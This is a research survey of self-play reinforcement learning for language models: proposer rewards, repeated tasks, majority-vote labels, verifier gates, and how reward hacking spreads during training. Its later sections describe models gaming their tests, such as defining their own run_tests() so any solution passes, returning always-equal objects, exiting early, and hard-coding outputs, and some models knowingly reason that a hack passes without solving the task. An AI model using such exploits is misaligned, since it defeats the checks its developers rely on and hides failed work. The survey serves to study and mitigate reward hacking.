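R-Zero also defines s differently, because it has no executor to supply the right answer. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and s is the share of attempts that agree with it. With eight attempts, a share of one in eight means that all the answers differ. A vague question with no right answer can earn the full reward if the solver interprets it one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest.

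Acikgoz and colleagues give a task the full difficulty reward if its success rate s falls within a band around one half, because a handful of attempts can't estimate s precisely. The reward falls off smoothly outside the band and drops to zero if no attempt succeeds, since tasks that are never solved are often ambiguous or impossible.

### What self-play has gained

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the two early systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 50.0% before training, 52.8% after Absolute Zero and 53.8% after R-Zero. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 41.8% to 46.9% with Absolute Zero and 47.9% with R-Zero.

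Work in 2026 moved on to agents. In Tool-R0, from February, the proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. Training improved the starting model's score on tool-use benchmarks by a relative 92.5%, and the trained model beat models trained on human-made examples.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), the proposer writes whole environments. Each one is a program that tracks a state, responds to the solver's actions and computes the reward. Training on games of this kind raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2% to 58.3%. Training on a fixed set of 400 hand-built environments raised it to only 53.0%. A version of SPADE that writes simulated tools raised the same model's score from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use.

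Explorer-Zero addresses long tasks, where the opening screen doesn't show the proposer what is possible. The proposer explores the environment and must complete its own task before the solver receives it. The state it leaves behind becomes the answer key. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.7% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 51.9% for the strongest competing self-play method and 62.7% for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. With 4-billion-parameter agents, Explorer-Zero outscored the same competing method by 18.7 points on AlfWorld and by 7.2 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

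It is less clear how much of these gains comes from training the proposer. In one run, *CompassPlay* trained only the solver role of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The model's average score on coding benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 55.0%, and adding Absolute Zero's proposer reward raised it to 56.9%. On mathematics, the solver-only run scored 48.0%, slightly above the 47.7% with the proposer reward. So on short code tasks, most of the benefit came from training the solver.

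In other systems, performance fell sharply without the proposer's training. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed both that training and the proposer's memory of past environments, their model ended at 40.5%, almost ten points below where it started. In *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a vision-language model on physics simulations, accuracy on one benchmark fell to 15% without proposer updates, and only 26% of the answers were still readable. An untrained proposer may be adequate for short functions but not for whole environments.

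### Repeated tasks

A difficulty reward doesn't reward the proposer for varying its tasks. If the solver still fails a maze half the time, the proposer gets the same reward for the maze's fortieth appearance as for its first. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their proposer without outside documents, it produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to the proposer sampling tasks to which it already assigns high probability. The proposer drifts towards clean, familiar tasks and generates too few of the rare but demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor or an unusual logical paradox.

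R-Zero penalises repetition directly, and *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adopts its method. Both group tasks that share many word sequences and reduce each task's reward in proportion to its group's share of the batch. If 16 tasks in a batch of 64 are near-copies and the penalty's coefficient is 1, each loses 0.25, while a task unlike any other loses 0.016.

A proposer can avoid a repetition penalty by rewording the same task. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnated early in training, at about the time the solver stopped improving, and that standard diversity measures did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem "Diversity Illusion". To address it, the paper adds a memory to the repetition penalty and measures diversity by the skills that tasks require.

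Using material from outside the model seems to be a more dependable way to keep tasks varied. Liu, Yu and colleagues show the proposer freshly sampled passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. By their measure, 100 environments written this way were equivalent to about 68 distinct ones, compared with 4 without the documents. They also cite work by Ivison in which proposers learned to game explicit diversity rewards, and outside documents kept tasks varied the longest.

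Smaller prompts can help in the same way. Acikgoz and colleagues draw the subject area, the number of tools and the number of correct calls at random for each task. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives its proposer different reference problems each time, so that it doesn't settle on one structure or industry.

Variety alone is not enough, though. The SPADE run that lost almost ten points had kept its documents, and its environments were as varied as the full system's.

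### Hard tasks with little to teach

Two tasks can have the same success rate but very different value. A model might succeed half the time both at multiplying two long numbers and at finding the gap in a proof, and a reward based on difficulty gives the proposer the same reward for each. Wei and colleagues describe questions that grew longer each round with added story text but no new constraints, while the solver's mathematics score stopped improving.

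One method uses a record of the solver's mistakes to guide the proposer. A separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the accepted answer and notes where the reasoning diverged, such as at a missing check that a solution lies in the allowed range. The proposer then writes new questions around the mistakes that recur most. This raised Qwen3-8B's average across nine benchmarks to 57.4%, 3.6 points above R-Zero's.

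Another approach adds a *guide*, a third model that scores each task's relevance. Bailey and colleagues introduced it in April 2026 in their Self-Guided Self-Play system, after finding that their proposer exploited its reward. In the version tested in *CompassPlay*, the proposer's reward is the guide's score times 1 − s, the solver's failure rate. A theorem with a relevance score of 0.2 that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns 0.175, while one with a score of 0.9 that it proves half the time earns 0.45. The guide is frozen during training, so if the proposer finds a kind of task that the guide scores too highly, it can keep producing that kind.

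Liu, Yu and colleagues look for tasks that the solver is ready to learn. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average without. The difference is small if the task is already easy or is impossible even with the hint. The rest of the reward favours environments that the solver wins 40–60% of the time. This combination reached the 58.3% average given above, while a signal that takes less compute, based on changes in the solver's success, reached 55.9%.

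A proposer could exploit this reward by writing hints that give the solution away. The prompt forbids it to reveal the exact answer, but one published hint comes close by supplying nearly the whole method. The solver's average score rises from 0 without that hint to 1 with it, but this increase is weak evidence that the solver was close to learning the task.

The most direct remedy is to reward the proposer for the solver's progress on chosen skills. An earlier system, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and measures how much the copy improves on reference problems. *CompassPlay* replaces this compute-intensive test with an estimate. It computes two changes to the model's parameters: one that would make a correct solution to the new task more likely, and one that would do the same for the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes,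 which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics gain was about as large as the variation in mathematics scores between runs, so the coding result is more reliable. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 109 for 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR.

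The same reward failed at first in theorem proving with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match it was to resubmit the theorem, often with only the names changed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Under a plain difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

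Multiplying the reward by the fraction of new tokens suppressed the copying. A near-copy with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a token overlap of 0.9 earns only 0.09, while a less similar task with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.35. With this correction, the method proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems as the method using the difficulty reward, in 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each was run only once. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

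### When the most common answer is wrong

If no program can compute the right answer, many systems use the solver's majority answer as the label. Suppose the proposer asks for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 does not satisfy the original equation, so the right answer is 3. If seven of twelve attempts include −2 and answer 1, the label becomes 1. Training then reinforces those seven attempts and makes the five correct ones less likely, so the error is more common in the next round.

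Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 generated questions per round. In ordinary self-play, the majority label was right for 83% of the questions after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Some of the drop may be because later questions were harder, but by the fifth round about a third of the labels the solver was learning from were wrong.

The filter removes doubtful labels by keeping a question only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. It would reject the seven-to-five split above, since 7/5 is 1.4. But it can't detect an error that most attempts share, and it would accept an eight-to-four split, where the shared mistake is more common. On the fifth round's questions, the record of past mistakes raised label accuracy from 65% to 72%, and the filter raised it to 75%.

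Checks that the model writes itself have a similar weakness. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sci-CoE* that such checks can agree with one another without separating right answers from wrong ones, because they share the same errors, repeat the same method or accept too much. They begin with a small set of questions with known answers. A check's reward is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, so a check that accepts everything gets nothing. The reward turns negative if the check rejects any correct solution. Later, on questions without known answers, they treat solutions that pass more than about 80% of the checks as correct. Errors that most checks share can then return, so they also reward variety among the checks.

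### How much a strict gate prevents

In May 2026, Pu and colleagues tested whether it matters more which tasks enter training or how training rewards them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in seven configurations, with three settings:

- The gate was either on, as described above, or off, which let in every task that the program could read.
- The solver earned its reward either for matching the executor's output or for agreement, where an answer given by k of 16 attempts earns k/16.
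- The proposer earned one minus the solve rate, measured either against the executor's output or against the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

Unlike in Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward had no exception for unsolved tasks, so an impossible task received the highest reward. Pu and colleagues repeated everything in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

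| Gate | Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 14 | 53 |
| On | true output | true output | 71 | 61 |
| On | true output | agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | own claim | true output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | true output | agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
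| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

Every configuration learned when the gate was on, even if neither role's reward used the true output, but every Python run collapsed when it was off. Under the agreement reward, all 16 attempts converged on the same wrong answer. Because they all earned full reward, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, and the solver could not recover. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its true accuracy was close to 0.

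Rewarding the true output did not prevent the Python runs from failing, because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, for example with the order in which Python listed a set. The tiny language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near their starting accuracy. So a reward for true outputs needs a gate only where the environment allows ambiguous tasks.

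Scoring the proposer against true outputs can speed up collapse. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the proposer's own claim. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer trained with true outputs wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts settled more quickly on a shared answer, and that this amplified the false signal in the solver's reward. They also argue that agreement comes most easily on ambiguous programs, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The evidence is the speed of collapse in one pair of configurations, both of which ended near zero.

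They then tested weaker versions of the gate, each of which admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. When 5% were admitted, held-out accuracy stayed at 67%, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Held-out accuracy was 65% when 20% were admitted and 0.4% when 40% were admitted. At 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of test question was still 33%, slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

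Small leaks had inconsistent effects. A 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, but a run with a strict gate for 150 steps and a 5% leak afterwards fell to 42% by step 450. Runs may just vary a lot in how they respond to leaks.

A strict gate on which tasks enter the pool doesn't ensure a steady supply of new ones, either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted those already stored. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks rather than loosening the gate.

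### Partial credit for wrong answers

Valid tasks don't help if answers are scored loosely. Hu, Jiang and colleagues adapted the Absolute Zero approach to physics with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and video. The proposer wrote scenes for a simulator, and the solver predicted quantities such as an object's later position or its starting velocity. The verifier gave partial credit for close answers, which was meant to prevent long stretches of zero reward early in training. Credit rose over 100 rounds of training, but exact accuracy stayed near zero.

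| What the solver predicts | Average credit | Exact answers | Rounds with no exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later motion | 0.373 | 0% | 100 of 100 |
| Starting conditions | 0.664 | 6.6% | 75 of 100 |
| A physical parameter | 0.787 | 5.4% | 83 of 100 |

The solver had learned to make safe guesses. It answered that an object started at rest in 746 cases, and it picked the middle value from the list of possible parameters in 145.

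The false credit also skewed task selection. The system scored each task's usefulness by applying a formula equivalent to R-Zero's to the average credit. A motion task with an average credit of 0.373 scores 0.75 out of 1, which marks it as close to ideal difficulty. If only exact answers earned credit, the task would score zero, because the solver never got one right.

PhysEvolve replaces partial credit with multiple-choice questions. The model designs each scene. The simulator then runs it twice from the same starting point, once with an object removed, and works out the correct option from the two results, so the model never sets the answer. Accuracy on questions about thrown objects rose from 46.1% to 54.9% in a single training run, compared with 45.9% for the version with partial credit. The gain over the whole benchmark was only 0.6 points.

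Multiple choice brings back a milder form of the problem. PhysEvolve chooses question families using a weight that depends on 4a(1 − a), where a is the solver's accuracy. A solver that guesses at random on four-option questions has an accuracy of 25%, which puts this term at three-quarters of its maximum. The weight is therefore a poor way to tell questions the solver is starting to understand from questions it only guesses at.

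### Bad tasks and verifiers that can be fooled

Yang, Fu and colleagues list curriculum collapse and environment errors as risks separate from reward hacking. Impossible and repeated tasks mainly waste computation, because an impossible task produces no update and a repeated one teaches the solver little. A task whose verifier accepts wrong answers is worse, because training then reinforces whatever behavior got the wrong answer accepted.

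Difficulty rewards can favour tasks with flawed tests. Suppose the proposer writes a programming problem with a flawed test, and one attempt in eight passes by exploiting the flaw while the honest attempts fail. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875, the same as for a fair problem of that difficulty, and the exploit gets a large positive advantage. Once the solver exploits the flaw every time, the proposer receives no reward for that task, but it can still be rewarded for tasks with flaws that the solver finds only sometimes. In principle, self-play could create a curriculum that teaches the solver to cheat, even if neither role starts with a general tendency to do so.

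An execution check doesn't catch flawed scoring code, because such code can still run. In SPADE, the proposer writes the code that computes the solver's reward. Games must pass syntax and execution checks. The tool-use version also tests that each environment resets consistently, and a language model checks that some tool can meet each success criterion. A game that awards points for an illegal move could pass all of these checks.

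Explorer-Zero compares the solver's final state with the one the proposer reached, which avoids the need for model-written tests. But it also gives partial credit for intermediate states, even if the solver later undoes them. Under the published formula, a solver that reaches every recorded intermediate state earns the full reward, whatever its final state. For example, if the task is to wash a mug and put it on the shelf, and the proposer recorded only the washing as an intermediate state, a solver that washes the mug and leaves it in the sink earns the full reward.

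The safer designs have the answer computed by a program that the model can't influence. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, the proposer writes problems such as how to divide limited materials between products, and established optimisation software computes the best value. The proposer's reward is the product of three scores, which measure whether the problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code reproduces that value, and how informative the problem's structure is. An invalid problem therefore gets zero reward. Replacing this graded reward with a pass or fail made the results worse.

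For many agentic tasks, no such program exists, and each new environment needs its own scoring code. Developers can inspect the verifiers of a fixed training set once, before training starts. But in a single SPADE run on games, the proposer can write about 2,400 environments during training, each with its own reward function.

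## How does a rare exploit take over a training run?

A rare exploit takes over in two stages, sampling and amplification. The policy first has to produce a response that exploits a flaw in the verifier, and more rollouts or more randomness make this happen sooner. That one response has little effect until training makes the exploit common. How fast it spreads also depends on how well honest solutions compete with it and how many tasks it works on.

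### How soon the first exploit appears

The chance of sampling an exploit at least once follows the pass@k formula, with k as the total number of rollouts. If each rollout has probability p of containing the exploit, the chance reaches 90% after about 2.3/p rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, that takes one step for an exploit found in 1% of rollouts, 90 steps for one found in 0.01%, and about 9,000 steps for one found in a millionth of rollouts.

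*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding environment where this wait is short. The policy is Qwen3-4B, and the tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the prompt doesn't show the function. If the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real tests, so a function that does nothing gives any solution full marks. The prompt contains no hint that this is possible.

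Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Each training step samples 16 responses to each of 16 problems, or 256 in all, which gives about 0.23 hacks or attempts per step and a 90% chance of at least one within ten steps. Hacks came to outnumber correct solutions only after 80 to 100 steps, so on these figures, most of that time went to amplifying the hack rather than finding it.

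The 0.09% starting rate is only a rough average. Evaluations in this environment use ten responses to each of 113 test problems. If the figure comes from one such evaluation, it reflects a single response out of 1,130, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.002% and 0.5%. A rate near the bottom of that range is unlikely, because it would give only about a one-in-three chance of even one attempted exploit within 80 steps, and hacking appeared in every untreated run. The figure also includes failed attempts, so the rate of exploits that earn a reward is lower than 0.09%.

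The hack rate may also differ on the 992 training problems and vary from one problem to the next. Deng and colleagues, who used the same loophole, sampled 1,024 responses to each problem to measure this. Suppose 1% of the problems account for all the hacks, each at a rate of 9%. The average is still 0.09%, but the chance of a hack within ten steps falls from 90% to 71%, because most steps include none of those problems. The policy would still almost certainly find the exploit well before step 80.

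### Why amplification starts slowly

GRPO strongly reinforces a lone hack in a group of 16 samples. But when 0.09% of samples are hacks, only about one group in 70 contains a hack, and the other groups don't reinforce it.

In a simplified model, one adjustable number, a logit, sets the probability of hacking on every problem, and every honest attempt fails. On average, GRPO pushes the logit up about 140 times more weakly when hacks make up 0.09% of rollouts than when they make up half. Each rise in the hack rate puts hacks into more groups, which strengthens the push and speeds up the next rise. The hack rate therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

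Correct solutions can also help the exploit spread. A response may solve the problem correctly and still define its own `run_tests()`. Since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, training reinforces the extra function along with the solution.

The exploit must also spread between problems. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the training set takes 62 steps, so by the time hacks take over, the policy has trained on each problem only once or twice and can't have learned the hack separately for each one.

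After 200 steps with no countermeasures, the models hacked 79% of the time on test problems with the loophole. In another 14% of cases, they gave a correct solution but also defined their own test function. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked. The evaluation used ten different names for the test function, so the models had learned more than the name run_tests(). Some of the models' test functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some contained only easy or incorrect test cases.

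Late in some runs, hacks alone replaced correct solutions with an added test function. Both get the same reward, so once the policy overwrites the tests nearly every time, the scoring no longer rewards solving the problem.

The exploit also emerged under several other versions of the prompt and the loophole, in one run each. One prompt explained that the real function raises an error when a test fails, so that the model could not mistake the function's purpose. The final hack rate was lower with this prompt, at about 21%.

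### Planting an exploit at a known rate

The LeetCode runs start from a single exploit rate, but *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, compares exploits with different starting rates. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, to write a story about an ancient forest. The reward included a hidden bonus for one word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word.

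| Word | Responses containing it before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, and the delay grew faster at low rates. A fivefold drop from 7.81% to 1.56% added 7 steps, while another fivefold drop to 0.31% added 27 steps. "Tuesday" had spread to 47.7% of responses when its run ended at step 100.

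Most of the long delays must have come after the word first appeared, while it was too rare to have much influence on training. Prime Intellect attributes the delays to an early search phase, but with 128 responses per step, even "Tuesday" had an 86% chance of appearing within the first ten steps.

The lowest rates are also uncertain. The six percentages correspond exactly to 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 responses out of 640, so the rates for the three rarest words appear to be based on three or fewer responses each. "Ocean" and "copper" may have been equally common at the start.

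In other runs, the hidden word was "silver". Its frequency stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. In every run where the word took over, the within-group variance of the hidden bonus peaked within two steps of the word reaching that frequency. This is expected for any pass-or-fail bonus, because its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of earning the bonus, and this is largest when p is one half.

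Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify may hold for a run without a time limit, but any real run has a fixed number of rollouts. These runs drew 12,800 each, so an exploit with a rate of one in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in a given run. With more rollouts or longer runs, training can amplify rarer exploits.

### Competition from the honest task

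How quickly "silver" took over also depended on the task. The prompts asked for a short text that met several requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. The total reward was a weighted average of the score for these requirements and the hidden bonus. Prime Intellect kept the bonus the same and changed how it scored the requirements.

| How the stated task earned its score | Score during training | Steps until half contain "silver" |
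|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once | near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | 0.67, rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | 0.72, rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the stated task was impossible or already solved. In both cases, all responses scored about the same on the task's requirements, so the hidden word accounted for most of the difference between their rewards.

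For example, suppose the bonus makes up 20% of the reward, and one of eight responses contains the word. If all eight meet every requirement, that response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.8, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. If instead four responses score 0.6 on the requirements and four score 0.9, the response with the word gets only +0.49 if it is one of the weaker four. If it is one of the stronger four, it gets +1.87, but part of that is for scoring higher on the requirements.

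A safeguard can make an exploit spread faster. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the word spread faster because the rule also excluded many ordinary words and kept the honest score from rising. A system message telling the model not to write about metals also sped up the spread, from 64 steps to 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 66 to 53 in a 3-billion-parameter one, possibly because mentioning metals made related words more likely.

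Each of these figures seems to come from a single run. Control runs that appear equivalent took 58 steps in one experiment and 64 in another, so small differences could be due to chance. The gap between 38 and 77 is less likely to be.

Work on more realistic tasks supports this. Wong and colleagues report that adding easier problems to the LeetCode training set can reduce hacking. Qwen3-4B solves only about 20% of the original problems, so easier ones give it more chances to earn a reward honestly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in models that had finished training. They gave five models puzzles and access to files containing a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Most of the models cheated more often as the puzzles became harder.

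In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal cause of cheating. They used everyday stories with no cheating in them to find a direction in a model's activations that represents a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a hack. Moderately reducing it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, which suggests that it contributes to the cheating. Reducing it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the signal did not distinguish hacks from honest failures, so in that model it may only reflect how badly the task is going.

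The keyword experiments show the direction of these effects more reliably than their speed. A keyword is an unusually easy exploit because it takes one word, fits into almost any response and earns the bonus every time. Overwriting a test takes several coordinated lines of code, and many exploits work only on certain tasks. Rarity was also confounded with how well a word suited the story. To fit in "Tuesday", the model wrote different kinds of stories, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, whereas fitting in "copper" changed little else. Some of the extra delay for "Tuesday" may therefore reflect how much of the response had to change.

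### Why an exploit might not take over

In theory, reinforcement learning need not favour exploits over honest solutions at all. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the penalty's coefficient. With a pass-or-fail reward, this multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor before rescaling. The verifier accepts exploits as well as honest solutions, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Training works like a filter that removes rejected responses and leaves the mix of accepted ones as it was.

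Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time, hacks it 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. With β at 0.2, the factor is e^5, or about 148. After training, the model solves the problem honestly 96.9% of the time and hacks it 0.5% of the time. Hacks become five times as common, but honest solutions still outnumber them 200 to 1.

The filter gives no such protection on problems the model can't solve. If the only accepted response is a hack that starts at a rate of 0.1%, its rate rises to 13% when β is 0.2 and to 96% when β is 0.1. Exploits can therefore take over the hard problems in a training set even if training never favours them over honest solutions.

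This could explain many of the hacks in the LeetCode runs. The starting model solved about 12% of the test problems, and the hacking models still gave correct solutions at least 14% of the time, so most of the hacks must have replaced failures. But the filter can't explain why so many correct solutions came with an added test function. A correct solution earns the same reward with or without the function, so correct solutions without it should have remained far more common. Instead, 14% of responses were correct and had the function, and at most 7% were correct without it.

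### Why real training changes the mix

The filter result describes the endpoint of an ideal process. Real training takes a limited number of small steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues describe two ways such training changes the ratio between accepted responses.

The ordinary policy gradient favours whichever accepted response is already more common. For two accepted responses to the same prompt, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

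(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − V)

where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities and V is the prompt's pass rate. If the honest solution has a probability of 20% and the hack 0.1%, the honest solution pulls further ahead. On problems that the model can often solve, this effect holds a rare exploit back.

The other effect works across prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When a response earns a reward on one problem, the update also makes similar responses more likely on other problems, and when the verifier rejects a response, the update makes similar ones less likely on other problems too. Updates from every problem therefore reinforce an exploit that works on all of them. If the exploit works on only one problem, updates from the others counteract it.

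Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every problem, and its overall pass rate is 60%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 on each problem where the grader accepts it and −0.6 on each problem where the grader rejects it. If the grader accepts it on three-quarters of the problems, its average advantage is +0.15 and it spreads. At one-quarter, the average is −0.35 and it dies out. In this simplified case, the answer spreads only if the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. As the pass rate rises during training, an answer that spread at first can start to decline.

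### Testing the effect on multiplication

Li and colleagues tested this with a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned the 64 products of the numbers from 2 to 9, writing each answer as two digits. For each product, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Every condition had the same number of accepted errors, but the conditions differed in whether each product had its own wrong answer or several products shared one.

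The *hack share* is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong, averaged over the products. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. When every product had a different wrong answer, the hack share fell to 0.025 and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 products shared the same wrong answer, the hack share rose to 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%.

The second figure averages ten very different runs, with hack shares from 0.02 to 0.56 and a median of 0.11. That average differs from the starting value by less than its margin of error, so by itself it doesn't show that the shared error spread. With the learning rate tripled, the hack share for the shared error rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60, while separate errors still declined. In a version with GRPO and sampled groups of eight, the share also rose substantially for the shared error and fell for separate ones.

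A control experiment by Li and colleagues supports the explanation. They gave each product its own copy of the network, so an update for one product could not affect another. The hack share was then almost the same whether or not the products shared a wrong answer.

The effect also depends on where the starting model makes the error. In the main experiment, earlier training had taught the network each wrong answer mainly on the products that accepted it, so training on the other products did little to counter it. In another experiment, the network initially gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all the products. Sharing parameters then helped suppress this answer even when half the products accepted it. The answer spread only when all the products accepted it and the learning rate was the higher one.

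Li and colleagues compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted two wrong answers for each of 64 products, one shared by all the products and one unique to each. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed all the unique ones, so each eliminated 64 false acceptances. Removing the shared error led to higher true accuracy than removing the unique ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The verifier's pass rate was at least 97.3% after either repair, so a developer who watched only that number would not have noticed the difference.

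At the low learning rate, most of the 8-point gap also appeared when the products shared no parameters, so parameter sharing explains little of it. At the higher rate, sharing seems to account for about 32 points of the 38-point gap.

A KL penalty pulls training back towards the filter result, which can lower accuracy. When each product had its own wrong answer, training without the penalty suppressed the wrong answers. Adding a strong penalty returned the hack share to its starting value and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

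The network is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the errors through supervised training, so the exact figures won't transfer to language models. But the mechanism fits the coding results. Overwriting run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, so it should spread. Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when solutions could pass by satisfying only the example tests. Faulty algorithms that happened to pass were fairly common at first, but each usually worked on only one problem. Hard-coding the expected outputs was much rarer but worked on every problem, and it came to dominate.

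### Early exploits can be accidents

A model can earn a reward from an exploit it didn't plan. For example, it might add a placeholder called run_tests() because programs often include one, and the verifier would give it a full score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, examined the reasoning that preceded exploits to see how often models find them without planning to.

The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on solutions that exploited flawed tests, then evaluated it on other kinds of exploit. The prompts included hints about each flaw. At several points in training, the group searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

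| Training checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits came from reasoning that looked like an ordinary attempt at the task. Between checkpoints 15 and 44, the overall exploit rate rose from 0.45% to 6.6%. If the examined exploits are representative, those with wording that made them look deliberate became more than thirty times as common, while the rest became about four times as common, so the apparently deliberate exploits account for most of the growth.

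A word search can miss a plan that is worded differently, and the first row covers only four exploits. But a failed estimation method supports the same conclusion. EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards one, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. At checkpoint 15, the estimate was about 90,000 times too low. EleutherAI had looked for deliberate exploits, but most of the real ones had begun with innocent reasoning.

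A developer who checks a starting model only for signs of intent could therefore miss the exploits that reinforcement learning will find first. But this evidence comes from supervised training, where the model learns from examples of exploits. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find exploits itself, so the pattern could be different.

### Warning signs before hacking becomes common

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar shift from apparently accidental to knowing exploitation in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, trained with reinforcement learning on programming contest problems. The tests had three loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program before the tests finished, or change the test configuration.

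In one example, the model was asked to sort a list. At step 40, it returned an object that was equal to everything and described this in its reasoning as a valid way to match the target. At step 140, it submitted the same trick, but wrote in its reasoning that this didn't solve the problem and would pass the tests anyway. Beigi and colleagues found a similar change when they showed the model a fixed set of hacks. It described them as correct solutions 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% of the time at step 200.

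They also used such questions to track three abilities during training. From about step 27, the model could judge whether a solution was correct. From about step 47, it could predict whether the tests would accept the solution, and from about step 103, it could explain how a wrong solution could pass. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

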